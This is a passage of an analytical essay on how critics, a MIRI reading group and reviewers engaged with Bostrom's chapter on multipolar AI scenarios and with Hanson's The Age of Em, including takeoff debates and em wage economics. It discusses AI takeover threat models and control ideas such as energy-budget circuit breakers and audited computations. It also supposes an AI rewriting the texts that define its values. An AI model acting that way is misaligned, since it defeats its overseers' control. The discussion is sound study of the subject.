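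He nevertheless brings in competition between AIs when he argues against the idea that almost any intelligent agent would want to preserve itself and its goals. If system A may build any successor it can think of, and system B may build only successors that continue its own identity, A has more designs to choose from and will probably build the stronger one. Keeping the same goals through every redesign is a handicap for the same reason. In a struggle among powerful AIs, the winners might be systems with little attachment to themselves or to any fixed goal.

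Goertzel complains that Bostrom acknowledges this possibility only vaguely and doesn't explore the world that might result. Chapter 11 explores a closely related possibility, in which minds hand over more and more of their functions until little of the individual remains. Goertzel doesn't cite that discussion, so he may have found it too thin or not connected it with his own point. It is therefore unclear whether he reinvented the idea, but his case shows that a critic with no attachment to the single-AI picture could arrive at the chapter's subject without using the chapter.

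Goertzel then drops the subject, saying that a simple contest between powerful AIs isn't terribly likely. He gives no argument there, but his earlier remarks suggest two. Superintelligences might fuse into a network, and advanced technology might create so much abundance that they would stop struggling over resources. The second reason conflicts with the Malthusian argument of chapter 11, that cheap copying can use up any abundance. Goertzel doesn't mention this problem, though he might have had an answer to it.

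Later in the article, Goertzel, who was leading an open-source AI project, presents having many AIs as a safeguard. He argues that open development makes it more likely that multiple AIs will emerge in different places for different purposes and have to coordinate with one another. He leaves open whether this balance would prevent disaster better than a single project, but guesses that it would. A balance of power could stop one AI from seizing control, but it would not stop wages from falling, since competition among the AIs pushes wages down.

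### The takeoff dispute

Reviewers did take one multipolar question seriously, which was whether a single project could get far enough ahead to rule the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about it on a shared blog in 2008 and debated it in person in 2011. The e-book that collects their exchange has at least 60 entries, and the transcript of the live debate alone takes up 62 pages.

Yudkowsky gave an early version of the case for a very rapid takeoff in a 1996 essay, which Goertzel quotes. Yudkowsky has since repudiated parts of it. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling still takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., which never exceeds four years no matter how many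 doublings there are. Real hardware would hit physical limits, but the example shows how feedback could turn steady progress into an explosion.

Hanson accepts that smarter machines may greatly speed up economic growth, but he doubts that one machine, built by a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, would go within weeks from losing to a single human to taking over the world. In his view, intelligence is the ability to do many mental tasks by combining many good specialized modules. Getting better at innovation in general would require improving thousands of modules, far more than a project as large as those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could manage. The rest of the world is also improving its software and usually selling the results, and feedback that helps everyone nearly equally won't give one project much of a lead.

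If a hypothetical project began with a thousandth of the world's capacity to improve software, it would need about ten more doublings than everyone else to catch up, since 2^10 is 1,024. To do this in five weeks, it would have to double every three and a half days, even if the rest of the world made no progress. Hanson compares the idea to that of someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging it alone and waving it about in the town square. He makes an exception for ems because an almost-working em is not very useful, so the final step could bring a sudden gain.

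This argument has substantive replies. Bostrom, as Hanson reports him, expects the gap between the first project and the second to be like the gaps between different countries' first nuclear weapons or rockets, which were years or decades. A fast takeoff would then be over before the runner-up began its own. Hanson learned from a paper that his opponent's main reason was architecture: a better overall design might let one system improve much faster than others. In a comment on Overcoming Bias, he replied that he had never seen architecture matter that much and that he still had little idea what Bostrom thought. Hanson had worked as an AI researcher for nine years but stopped some twenty years before his review, so his experience is modest evidence about later designs.

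The forum post *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* identifies the central issue as whether improvement is "lumpy", meaning that a few insights could make a system better at almost everything. According to the post, Hanson regards this as a mere postulate, while Yudkowsky claims to derive it from general principles. A commenter on Hanson's review argued instead that a change of perspective can beat any number of better modules. The examples were handwashing by doctors, which cut deaths before anyone invented new tools, and the shipping container, which reorganized world trade. These are better evidence for rapid change than for a lasting lead, because other hospitals and shipping companies could copy both innovations.

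This exchange counts as engagement, since both sides gave reasons and Hanson ended his review by asking what he was missing. It was also unusual, because Hanson had read a few dozen reviews online and only two, both on GoodReads, mentioned his problem with the book's premise. His count is informal and dates from the book's first weeks.

### Many AIs as an objection and as a danger

In his review, Hanson objects to Bostrom that no single AI will take over, because many other AI projects will improve along with it. Chapter 11 describes the dangers of a world with many AIs, where competition may impoverish people or select for minds that feel nothing. Anyone persuaded by Hanson's objection should therefore worry more about these dangers. A reader whose confidence in a multipolar world rises from 20% to 80% after reading Hanson now thinks thescenario in chapter 11 is four times as likely.

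None of the six pieces draws this connection. Hanson's piece touches on chapter 11 only in remarking that, on Bostrom's view, a later software explosion would produce a singleton even if the transition to ems didn't. That resembles the third part of the chapter, on how a multipolar world might end, but Hanson doesn't discuss what would happen before then. He knew the subject, since his own book on it appeared two years later. He also didn't think that having many AIs would keep humans safe in the long run. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* reports that Hanson expects artificial life eventually to conquer the earth and to be quite unlike us, although he doubts foom.

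Hanson's readers could also take his objection as a reason not to worry. On Econlib (2013), Caplan agreed that a superintelligence, if one came along, would arrive gradually and in a decentralized way. He then gave reasons for finding the whole subject uninteresting, but these were doubts that superintelligence is plausible rather than arguments that competition would be harmless.

The structure of Bostrom's main argument helps explain why reviewers discussed the objection but not the danger. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (4)* (2014), part of a long blog series on the book, reconstructs the case for doom from three theses, beginning with the claim that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over all others. To attack that thesis, a critic has to argue that there will be capable rivals but doesn't have to discuss how they will behave. Chapter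 11 is therefore little help to a reviewer who wants to refute the book, and one who wants to defend the main argument doesn't need it.

### How much the omission shows

Leaving out the New Yorker profile, three of the five reviews discuss chapter 9, two discuss chapter 12, and none discusses chapter 11. Chapters 10 and 13 are each discussed in one review, so a paragraph about chapter 11 in a single review would have brought it level with them.

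The five reviewers discussed the four control chapters in 7 of 20 possible cases, or 35%. If each reviewer had an independent 35% chance of discussing chapter 11, the probability that all five would omit it is 0.65^5, or about 12%. At 20%, the rate for chapters 10 and 13, that probability is 33%. The reviewers were also not fully independent, because Brundage had read Hanson. The omission is slight evidence for sidelining, much weaker than none out of five would suggest on its own.

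Hanson, Davis, Geist and Goertzel all doubted important parts of Bostrom's route to a dominant AI, yet none of them discussed chapter 11, on multipolar scenarios, in the text coded here. Whatever led them to leave it out did not depend on their believing that a single AI would dominate.

They may still have absorbed the book's framing of the question. Goertzel warns that people who disagree with a forceful group can end up debating the issues on the group's terms, which draws attention away from other perspectives. He was writing about the idea that intelligent systems maximize goals or rewards, but his point applies equally to the number of AIs. He prefers the theory of "open-ended intelligence", whose proponents start from a distributed population of interacting agents. Ordinary reviewing would produce much the same pattern, though, because the singleton scenario is Bostrom's central thesis,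 and a critic who thinks it wrong will naturally attack it before turning to a chapter about the alternative.

Davis's choice of what to criticize then affected what others discussed. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* argued that Davis had attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom made, for instance that building a generally intelligent machine is easy. Since Davis had not criticized chapter 11, MIRI had no occasion to defend it. A reader with little connection to MIRI or Bostrom's institute posted a separate reply, *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommended the book together with some of the responses to it, and described it as paying particular attention to "a particular kind of accident risk". This is a fair short description, but no one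 reading it would expect the book to have a chapter on the economics of digital labour.

### A retrospective from 2024

A decade later, Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* did include a point from chapter 11. It summarizes the book in 14 points that roughly follow the order of the chapters. Point 9, which comes between the types of AI from chapter 10 and the problem of giving an AI values from chapter 12, is that the results of machine "optimisation" are likely to be Malthusian for humanity. Six other points correspond to the four control chapters. If these seven points were divided by page count, chapter 11 would get about two, so one is not a striking shortfall.

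The wording of the point matters more than the count, because the Quillette summary doesn't mention competition or copying, which produce Bostrom's Malthusian result. Among points about "a superintelligence", the point reads like one more thing a single powerful machine might do to us. This fits the sign of restatement described earlier, though a one-line summary has to drop something and the wording doesn't strictly exclude many machines.

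The rest of the article is about takeoff, goals and control. It argues at length that computers may never be conscious and offers this as a reason to doubt that they will develop hostile wills, describing ChatGPT as a "zombie librarian" that is useful and no existential threat. Machines without consciousness are also a second theme of chapter 11, but there they are a cause for concern. Bostrom's worry does not require hostility, only that unconscious workers do the work more cheaply than conscious ones.

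## Chapter-by-chapter discussion in the 2014–2015 reading group

Reviewers choose which chapters to write about, but participants in MIRI's online reading group on *Superintelligence* had little choice, because the group went through the whole book at a fixed pace. From September 2014 to the end of March 2015, Katja Grace published a weekly post on LessWrong about the next part of the book, usually half a chapter, and readers discussed it in the comments. Chapter 11 took up three of the 29 weeks, or 10%, the same as its share of the pages.

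Every post had much the same layout. Grace summarized the reading with page numbers, quoted someone with a different view, added her own notes and suggested research projects, then posted questions in the comments to start the discussion. MIRI invited newcomers, even people without time to read the book, so some who commented on chapter 11 may not have read it.

The reading group was a hard audience for chapter 11, since Yudkowsky had founded LessWrong and MIRI organized the reading. If picturing a single AI makes readers less interested in many AIs, this group should have shown it.

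### How much readers commented

LessWrong's *Reading Group* index page lists the number of comments on each post. The figures below date from April 2025 and had not changed by February 2026.

| Chapters | Weeks | Comments in each week | Weekly average | Comments per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 (control) | 13–16 | 48, 28, 30, 38 | 36 | 4.5 |
| 11 (multipolar scenarios) | 17–19 | 38, 52, 35 | 42 | 4.8 |
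| 12 (control) | 20–22 | 21, 33, 11 | 22 | 2.7 |
| 13 (control) | 23–25 | 98, 47, 12 | 52 | 8.3 |
| All four control chapters | 13–16, 20–25 | | 37 | 4.9 |

Readers left 366 comments over the ten control weeks, 2.9 times as many as the 125 on chapter 11. The control readings also had 2.9 times as many pages, so the comment totals don't suggest that the group neglected multipolar scenarios.

The match is partly luck, because one busy week can move the averages a good deal. Week 23 covered coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what we would want if we knew more and thought better. Its 98 comments are more than a quarter of the control total, and without them the control average falls from 37 to 30. For Chapter 11, about 20 of the 52 comments in week 18 belong to one long argument about poverty and copying, and without them the chapter's average falls from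 42 to 35.

Interest also declined over the series. The first five weeks averaged 147 comments and the last four fewer than 23. Chapter 11 came in the middle of the control chapters, which offsets some of the effect of this decline, but the adjacent weeks are a fairer comparison. The three weeks before chapter 11 averaged 32 comments and the three weeks after it averaged 22. Chapter 11 averaged 42, about 55% above the average for those six weeks.

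The size of this lead depends heavily on which weeks we compare, because there are so few. Of the 84 ways to pick three weeks from weeks 14–22, only three total 125 comments or more, so a random pick would at least match chapter 11 about 4% of the time. If we widen the range to weeks 13–25 to include all the control chapters, 86 of the 286 possible picks (30%) reach 125. The counts are good evidence that readers didn't avoid chapter 11, but not that they preferred it.

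The holidays may also have made chapter 11 look better by comparison. Grace posted weeks 15 and 16 on 23 and 30 December, when many people were presumably away, which could explain the low numbers just before chapter 11 but not the lower ones in late January and February. The chapter had no advantage in votes, with an average of 10 points for its three posts and 12 for the ten control posts.

Two other weeks came close to the subject of many AIs. Week 7 covered whether one project could gain a decisive lead over its rivals, the question reviewers argued about most. It has 60 comments, fewer than the weeks before and after it (68 and 96). Week 28, on collaboration between projects, has 21, the same as each of the two weeks before it. So in this group, the objection that many AIs will arise together didn't crowd out discussion of what they might do, though it seems to have done so in the reviews.

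Week 22 has the fewest comments, with 11. It covered the end of chapter 12, on shaping the motives of emulations and on building systems whose many parts keep one another in check. This was the control material closest to a world of many minds, but the low count is weak evidence of sidelining, because week 25, a general list of design choices for an AI's goals, has only 12 comments. Readers also evidently had no general aversion to ems, since week 18, which was largely about them, has 52.

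### What they said about many AIs

In her notes to *Superintelligence 17* (2015), the post for the first part of chapter 11, Grace wrote that Bostrom's brief treatment of multipolar outcomes probably doesn't reflect a broader consensus that a singleton is more likely or more important. Hanson was the only supporter of the opposite view she named, and she called him perhaps its loudest proponent. This is one insider's impression, and there could be a consensus despite one loud dissenter. Still, it shows that Grace, who ran MIRI's reading group, thought the book's emphasis needed a caveat.

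Grace also suggested seven research projects in week 17 and seven more in week 18. Their topics included how likely many superintelligences are compared with one, how to avoid Malthusian outcomes, and which measures would help bring about a good multipolar world. She suggested three for week 20, which was about giving an AI values. No commenter in any of these weeks volunteered to take one up.

The next table sorts the comments from weeks 17 and 18 by main subject. The numbers are approximate because many comments touch on several subjects.

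| Main subject | Week 17 | Week 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening questions, apparently from Grace | 6 | 5 |
| Wages, work and population | 16 | 15 |
| How likely a multipolar outcome is | 3 | 0 |
| Signalling and art | 7 | 2 |
| Evolution, values and whether the outcome would be good | 4 | 16 |
| Rules for copying | 0 | 13 |
| Other | 2 | 1 |

Only three comments in week 17 discuss whether a multipolar world is likely. One reader thought it wouldn't arise unless somebody pushed for it, because armed forces would use the first superintelligence to stop others from building one. Someone replied that ems could produce a multipolar world before superintelligence existed. Another pointed out that the argument assumes the first superintelligence would have a decisive advantage, which it might not have if progress is incremental. In this small exchange, one reader gave reasons for rejecting the multipolar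 scenario, and the others disputed those reasons.

Most of the discussion that week was about economics. Grace had asked whether wages would eventually fall below subsistence unless a singleton or some other powerful force prevented it. One reader found the evolutionary argument clear and asked how soon the fall would happen. Another suggested that people could escape by spreading through the universe faster than their numbers grew. The reply was that the reachable volume grows at most with the cube of time, while population can grow exponentially. Between year 10 and year 20, for example, the volume would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold.

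Some of these exchanges went beyond what Bostrom says in the chapter. One commenter observed that giving capital to everyone without it would, in effect, keep transferring wealth away from groups that limit their fertility. The reply extended this to politics. Many people think that everyone should be able to vote, almost everyone should be able to reproduce, and nobody should be able to buy an election. It becomes hard to keep all three if anyone can pay to create new minds, since the rich can manufacture voters. A third reader expected people to solve the problem by refusing to treat digital minds as persons.

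Seven comments, nearly a fifth of the week's discussion, were about Bostrom's idea that much human art serves to signal wealth and that auditing might one day replace it. Readers asked why men don't already court women with certified bank statements, and a professional artist found the idea chilling. The topic has little to do with safety, though one would expect such a digression in any reading group.

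The danger most relevant to the charge of neglect came up once in week 17. A reader imagined competition gradually eliminating pleasure, love and perhaps consciousness, until the universe consisted of processes that "move energy around with near perfect efficiency, but for no reason". Nobody replied to this comment. The following week, Grace asked how to find out whether happiness and consciousness would survive further evolution. One reply recommended a great deal of neuroscience and explained why the question is hard. The others were about happy neighbours and whether people can train themselves to be happier.

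Readers handled the related worry that competition will change what people value better. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, one person argued that history looks like progress only because we judge it by the values that won. Values have drifted slowly so far while abilities have grown, the commenter said, but a large drift would leave our descendants with lives we would consider worse. Another reader answered that ethics is a coordination mechanism and pushes in the opposite direction, with no guarantee about which tendency will prevail. The exchange turned into a debate about how easily human values could be lost.

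Readers similarly disagreed about whether a rich society would allow the harsh em economy. An optimist expected the people who first build emulations to be the wealthiest in history and to take the right to a comfortable life more seriously than we do. One reader replied that people who share an ethical principle must still coordinate to act on it. Another imagined that 99% of the population each make one copy of themselves a year, while the other 1% do the same but add an extra copy every ten years. If copies behave like their originals, the larger group doubles each year and the smaller one multiplies by 2.1, a relative gain of 5%. The minority would become the majority after about 94 years.

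### Hanson and the citizen units

The long argument in week 18 began with a comment that earning a low wage is not like being a slave. Someone addressed its writer as Robin, so it was almost certainly Hanson's. He argued that most people in history were poor but did not live like slaves, and that ems could work long hours for little pay without hunger, sickness or pain. A critic replied that if such comforts distracted ems from work at all, competition would favour ems that were indifferent to them. Hanson granted that the surroundings couldn't be too distracting but thought they could still be luxurious.

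Grace was less worried than Bostrom about biological humans. In her notes for the week, she wrote that they were unlikely to end up very poor and living off tiny savings. She thought they would do well as long as they owned some capital, kept most of it safe from theft and didn't multiply too much, and these conditions didn't seem especially hard to meet. This is another reasoned disagreement, but it concerns human poverty and doesn't address the possibility that the machines replacing us would feel nothing.

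The argument then moved on to a remedy. One reader proposed treating a person and all their copies as a single "citizen unit", with a fixed number of votes, a basic income and responsibility for supporting its own members. A unit that copied itself recklessly would impoverish only itself, which removes the incentive behind Bostrom's Malthusian mechanism. (Bostrom's own remedy works in much the same way.)

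Other readers looked for ways this would fail. Copies diverge, and a copy that has changed enough is more like a grown child, so the law would need to set a point after which the copy may leave and the unit may no longer delete it. The proposer suggested a yearly quota of departures, tied to economic growth. A harder objection was that units devoted to competition would attack the more relaxed ones by force, hacking, propaganda or politics. When the proposer assumed a monopoly of power to prevent such attacks, the critic answered that any legal system is feasible on that assumption, and that the assumption leads back to a singleton.

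The readers in this exchange started from competing minds, asked what would keep the peace among them, and concluded that only a single power could. Their argument was about enforcement and presented a singleton as a possible solution to multipolar dangers, though it could be mistaken for a restatement of the multipolar problem as a single-AI problem.

Week 19 has a better example of restatement. The reading was about how a multipolar world might later unify, and at least a dozen comments considered whether copies of one person would cooperate, which is directly relevant to Bostrom's superorganisms. But one reader returned to the question of how anyone could program a machine to care, which "haunts" the idea of a friendly AI. At least six comments followed, all about what it would mean for an AI to care and none about competition. One person's preoccupation started this thread, so it is weak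 evidence about the group as a whole.

### Did the discussion lead to safety questions?

Comments on the control chapters are about safety almost by definition, so a fairer comparison counts comments that suggest a way to make things turn out better or criticize such a suggestion. Excluding the opening questions, about 2 of 32 comments do this in week 17, about 12 of 47 in week 18, and about 7 of 16 in week 20, the first week on chapter 12.

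A much larger share of comments were practical in the control week (44%) than in the two multipolar weeks together (18%), though both had seven practical comments per week. Both comparisons are fragile because the argument about citizen units made up most of the total for chapter 11.

Grace's choice of material also influenced what people discussed. In week 17, she cited the economist Tyler Cowen as a dissenter, who holds that smart machines will always complement people. He thinks a doctor would become more of a therapist and motivational coach, and the rich would employ many others as something like personal servants. In *Superintelligence 20* (2015), she quoted Davis's proposal to have an AI obey the moral standards of admirable dead people. Unsurprisingly, readers talked about jobs in the first case and safety in the second.

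One reader objected to Davis's proposal that if the programmers identify the admirable people by pointing to certain books, the AI could rewrite the books. Someone answered that the goal system could refer to the original people instead of any record of them. Others thought that Davis underestimated how many moral questions a much more advanced civilization would face, and how badly old standards might handle them. The remaining discussion was mostly about what the value-loading problem includes and whether human values are simple or complex. Nobody that week mentioned that there might be other AIs.

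Competition did come up in week 16, on tool AIs, which would give answers or plans without pursuing goals of their own. Readers proposed some concrete safeguards, such as a fixed energy budget that a circuit breaker enforces, or a record of the AI's computations from which inspectors pick parts that the AI can't predict. Grace had noted that people are slow and scarce compared with machines, so there might be strong pressure to let AIs make decisions themselves. A commenter asked whether anything would work better than a treaty against this. The reply doubted that people would be so slow or scarce, and added that tools might be needed for only about ten years. This was a question about multipolar dangers, and it arose naturally from a chapter on control. (At least one of that week's 38 comments dates from 2019 or later, because it recommends a paper from that year.)

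Practical questions could go unanswered in either kind of week. In week 17, Grace asked whether we should do anything in advance about very low wages or very high populations, and in week 20 she asked whether any of the methods for giving an AI values looked promising. Nobody replied to either question. The opening questions also inflate the comment counts of the quieter weeks more than those of the busy ones, making up about a quarter of the comments in week 20 but only a tenth in week 18.

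Grace's readers showed little of the pushback expected from an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense. They argued with Hanson about slavery and with one another about voting rights for copies, and hardly anyone called the subject irrelevant. But this doesn't rule out a bubble among people who never joined the group. Its members had volunteered to read the book, and those still commenting in January had stayed through months of declining participation.

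A reading group also cannot show what its members would have chosen to discuss without a schedule, or what they worked on afterwards. Links to its posts provide a small clue. Excluding the group's own pages, posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum link to the week 17 post six times, most recently in 2025, and to the week 20 post six times.

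## How reviewers and safety writers received The Age of Em

Reviewers of *The Age of Em* could hardly leave out competition between many minds, since the whole book is about it. But Hanson doesn't present the em world as a disaster, so someone could review the book at length without asking whether a world of many AIs would be dangerous. The points reviewers disputed with Hanson are therefore better evidence than the number of reviewers.

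### Who reviewed the book

Hanson's website for the book, Age of Em, quoted 37 reviews in January 2026. Authors tend to quote praise on their websites, though Hanson also quoted Andrew Hickey's verdict that the book may be "one of the most inadvertently horrifying works ever created". *Age of Em Criticism*, Hanson's 2016 tally of objections, named 11 early reviewers, but the website quoted only seven of them. The other four were Caplan, the writers for Reason and the Financial Times, and one of two from the Guardian. If the website quoted the same share of all reviews, there were about 58 (37 × 11/7). This is probably an underestimate, because Hanson compiled both lists and would have left any review he never saw out of both.

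| Group | Reviews on the website |
|---|---|
| Press and magazines | 9 |
| Economists | 3 |
| Futurists | 4 |
| People close to AI safety | 5 |
| Other academics and bloggers | 16 |

The five people close to AI safety are the blogger Scott Alexander, Bostrom's Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg, the investor Peter McCluskey, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and Ariel Conn, who wrote for the Future of Life Institute. This grouping takes some judgement, since Sandberg is also a futurist. The five make up 14% of the total, a respectable share for a small field.

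Most of the quotations are about how odd or enjoyable the book is. At least seven call it or its world strange or weird, and three describe its future as horrifying, hellish or dystopian. None mentions competition or AI risk. Publicity quotations are weak evidence of what the rest of a review contains, but Hanson's tally gives a similar picture of the early press. Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times found some of his forecasts about romance old-fashioned. Ronald Bailey of Reason summarized the book in detail and barely evaluated it. Zoe Williams of the Guardian came closest to discussing a multipolar danger when she used the book to ask how a world without work would distribute resources.

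### Wages and growth

Two of the early reviewers in Hanson's tally disputed his prediction that wages would fall nearly to the cost of running an em. Neerav Kingsland, an education reformer, suggested that copying oneself might become taboo. The economist Peter St Onge thought ems would cost so little to run that the value of their work could not fall that low, however many there were. Hanson replied to both that the value of an extra worker was very low for most of the time before industrialization, despite taboos against having children.

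Suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run and earns $5. Whoever controls the file can make $4 an hour by running another copy, and will keep adding copies until the wage falls close to $1. A taboo would prevent this only if almost everyone with a suitable worker to copy obeyed it, because a single group that ignored it could supply the whole market. St Onge's objection would hold only if demand for such work grew as quickly as people could add copies.

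In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, McCluskey asked whether Hanson meant that wages would be 1% above subsistence or 50%, a difference he considered important. Hanson replied in a comment that he would guess 10% is typical. McCluskey also doubted that ems would be poor in any objective sense, since one could equally call them rich people with high living expenses.

Caplan's main economic objection was to Hanson's fast doubling times, which he called the book's "single craziest claim" on Econlib. An economy that doubled every month would be growing 180 times as fast as one that doubled every 15 years, and Caplan said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. He expected bottlenecks in natural resources, land and regulation, and thought zoning alone could be enough to prevent such fast growth. Hanson replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out the earlier jumps to farming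 and industry. Caplan answered in Bet On It's *The Age of Em* that monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks. He put the probability of such growth, given ems, at one in a million at most, and predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree.

Caplan cited no survey for this figure, but his doubts seem reasonable because Hanson's historical evidence consists of so few jumps. Those doubts have little bearing on whether competition would be dangerous, since wages could still fall even if slower growth gave people more time to respond.

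In the Washington Monthly, the political scientist Henry Farrell doubted that anyone can forecast a society in this way. He argued that Hanson relies on institutions converging quickly on efficient forms, whereas real firms often resemble one another because of politics and imitation. In his Overcoming Bias post *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, Hanson compared his work to forecasting climate. He argued that we can predict that carbon emissions will shift the average temperature, even though nobody can predict the temperature on a given day decades ahead.

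Farrell also noticed that Hanson's markets leave little room for hierarchy. He preferred the novels of Hannu Rajaniemi, in which vast hierarchies exploit emulated minds, and the techniques for making those minds are also used to reshape and break them. Hanson asked whether this wasn't exactly the kind of general forecast that Farrell considered impossible. That is a fair reply to Farrell's scepticism, but it doesn't rule out the darker scenario.

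### Whether other AI would come first

Alexander's May 2016 *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex is about 9,000 words long and full of praise. He accepted nearly everything Hanson says would follow from cheap ems, but doubted that ems would arrive before other human-level AI.

In surveys, AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years, sooner than the century Hanson estimated for ems. Hanson preferred to rely on what experts told him informally, which was that their own subfields had come 5–10% of the way to human-level AI in 20 years. At that pace, getting all the way would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson also expected progress to slow, and Alexander reported Hanson's estimate as at least 400 years.

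Alexander complained of a double standard. Hanson had set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, but for emulation he relied on a few hopeful futurists and apparently asked no neuroscientists. Alexander also argued that engineers usually get a machine to do a job long before they can copy the animal that does it. The Wright brothers' first plane, for example, did not flap its wings. In 2016, brain emulation researchers were still struggling to simulate a nematode, a worm with very few neurons.

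In Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016), McCluskey found that Alexander had been slightly unfair to Hanson on one point. Alexander had mocked Hanson for using a study of farm research to show that more funding brings less than proportionate progress, but elsewhere in the book Hanson also cites a study of all research spending in 30 countries. McCluskey himself objected to Hanson's use of the median subfield, which makes sense if human-level AI needs progress on many separate problems, but not if one successful approach makes the others obsolete. He gave the example of neural networks overtaking genetic algorithms, and the later success of neural networks in vision and language supports his objection.

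McCluskey also expected ems to speed up AI research, partly because people could make them somewhat more intelligent. He thought this alone might more than double the rate of progress. Given Hanson's assumptions about ems, he saw perhaps a 15% chance that Hanson was basically right about when other AI would arrive. He thought the book would still be valuable if an em world lasted only ten subjective years.

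In a footnote, McCluskey said he could find no complaint from Alexander about Bostrom doing something similar. The experts Bostrom surveyed had expected decades to pass between human-level AI and superintelligence, yet he concentrated on a much faster takeoff. If Alexander did hold the book on many minds to a stricter standard than the book on a dominant AI, that would be a weak sign of sidelining, since it concerns one missing complaint by someone who wrote 9,000 words about Hanson's book.

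Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias, *Alexander on Age of Em*, hardly touches the question of timing. He claimed expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next huge social change, but less on how likely that was. He said more about whether ems would soon lead to other AI. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list discussion, Hanson (2016) compared brains to tangled financial software from decades ago. He argued that it would be very hard to extract a clean, general financial system from dozens of such programs in compiled form, without the readable source code, and that extracting a generic mind from copies of human brains would also be very hard. Rafal Smigrodzki replied that ems would not be much like today's software, which makes the analogy risky.

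The order of arrival may matter less to biological humans than this debate suggests. If 400 years of AI research at the human pace remained when ems arrived, ems working a thousand times faster would finish it in about five months. Experiments and new hardware would slow them down, but the result is compatible with Hanson's guess that the em era would last only a year or two.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became a prominent AI forecaster, connected the em scenario to AI safety in a comment on Alexander's review. He expected superintelligent AI to follow soon after the ems and asked who would build it and how carefully. Ems would think much faster than humans, which would make precautions easier, but they would also compete fiercely, and some would have modified minds with strange, unethical values. He thought humans might survive if at least one superintelligence had decent values and most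 factions respected the law, but he still called the scenario gloomy. Kokotajlo treated the control problem as one that arises within a multipolar world and is made harder by competition.

### Minds that only work

Alexander's greatest fear was what competition would do to the ems themselves. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to drive her child to football practice. The company then replaces the workers with robots, the inventor with a search algorithm and the chief executive with software. Banks that lend only to increase their own value replace the shareholders, and the only customers left are other companies that need trucks for raw materials. Each replacement is profitable, but eventually nobody is left to benefit from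 what the economy produces.

Alexander called this the "ascended economy", cautiously credited the idea to the philosopher Nick Land, and thought the em world would be an early stage of it. Employers could suppress ems' sexual desires, give them the equivalent of permanent stimulants, or take control of their brains' reward centres. Such workers would think only of the task in front of them, and Alexander wasn't sure what it would mean to call them conscious.

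This is very close to Bostrom's worry about unconscious workers in chapter 11, but Alexander doesn't credit Bostrom with the idea in his review. In aleph.se's *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, Sandberg connected it to Bostrom's essay "The future of human evolution" rather than to the chapter. Both writers took the danger seriously but found other sources for it. That fits the sign of reinvention without citation, though Alexander did name a source and Sandberg named the right author.

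Hanson objected that Alexander saw value only in leisure. He pointed out that Alexander had a demanding job as a psychiatrist and wrote long essays on the side, which made him the kind of person an em economy would copy. He also argued that the traits Alexander expected to disappear are useful at work. Breaks raise productivity, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and friendship help people build alliances. Competition would therefore favor repairing and reusing the human mind over stripping it down.

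A commenter on Hanson's post explained why this might not last. If an altered em does the same work with 10% less computing power, employers will prefer it. The researchers who made the alteration could charge 5% of its wages and still leave the employer better off. Across a whole industry, that fee would be so lucrative that many people would look for such alterations. Hanson's argument requires the useless parts of a mind to be few or hard to remove, while Alexander's requires people to find them quickly. Hanson limited his claim to the early em era.

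He didn't address the possibility that bosses could control their workers' reward centres. That may be the hardest part of Alexander's case to answer, because a worker controlled this way could keep every productive human trait and still want only to finish the task.

Alexander's ranking of the outcomes helps explain why someone could fear multipolar dangers and still work on a single AI. He called the ascended economy a dystopia, but thought that ordinary humans might live comfortably on their investments in isolated communities while it grew around them. If the economy contained no conscious minds, or only contented ones, one could regard it as morally neutral. He judged this slightly worse than a friendly superintelligence and much better than we have any right to expect. On that view, an unfriendly superintelligence is the more urgent problem. This resembles argued rejection, but Alexander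 ranked the danger below another one rather than dismissing it. After readers questioned the idea, he returned to it in *Ascended Economy?* on Slate Star Codex.

Caplan made a similar prediction about the workers but argued for it differently. He asked why employers would copy anyone except the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics who never complain. He also expected ems to be slaves. Hanson replied that slavery has been rare in history and that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour. Caplan countered that Stalin's nuclear scientists built a bomb quickly under threat of death.

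Caplan's best argument was that an owner of copied slaves would know how much each could produce. An owner who threatens to kill every slave below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine in ten, which is usually ruinous. If the slaves were copies of a few well-known people, the owner could set quotas that are harsh but achievable. Hanson thought the way the process begins would prevent this, because the first scans would destroy the original brain. The first people scanned would therefore either expect decent treatment or die against their will.

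Hanson and Caplan then argued about how much of the book depends on docile ems. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson says he challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan reported that they were 80% wrong. Hanson counted 63%, and attributed half of that to Caplan's assumption that ems would be literally robot-like.

Hanson also observed that Caplan and Alexander both expected competition to degenerate into hell unless strong moral feelings or other contingent circumstances prevented it. He quoted a passage in which Alexander says that we are unusually safe from "multipolar traps" now, and doubts that people will coordinate well enough later unless something far more powerful than all of us intervenes. The *Superintelligence* reading group's argument over citizen units had also ended with a single power as the remedy for competition.

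Hanson had expected such fears from non-economists but was surprised to hear them from Caplan. Caplan did not see his prediction as a reason to prevent ems. He thought docile workers would pose no threat to humanity, and he hoped the em era would come. He also doubted that Hanson could treat ems as people without first settling whether they are conscious, since enslaving them harms nobody if they aren't.

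### What would happen to biological humans

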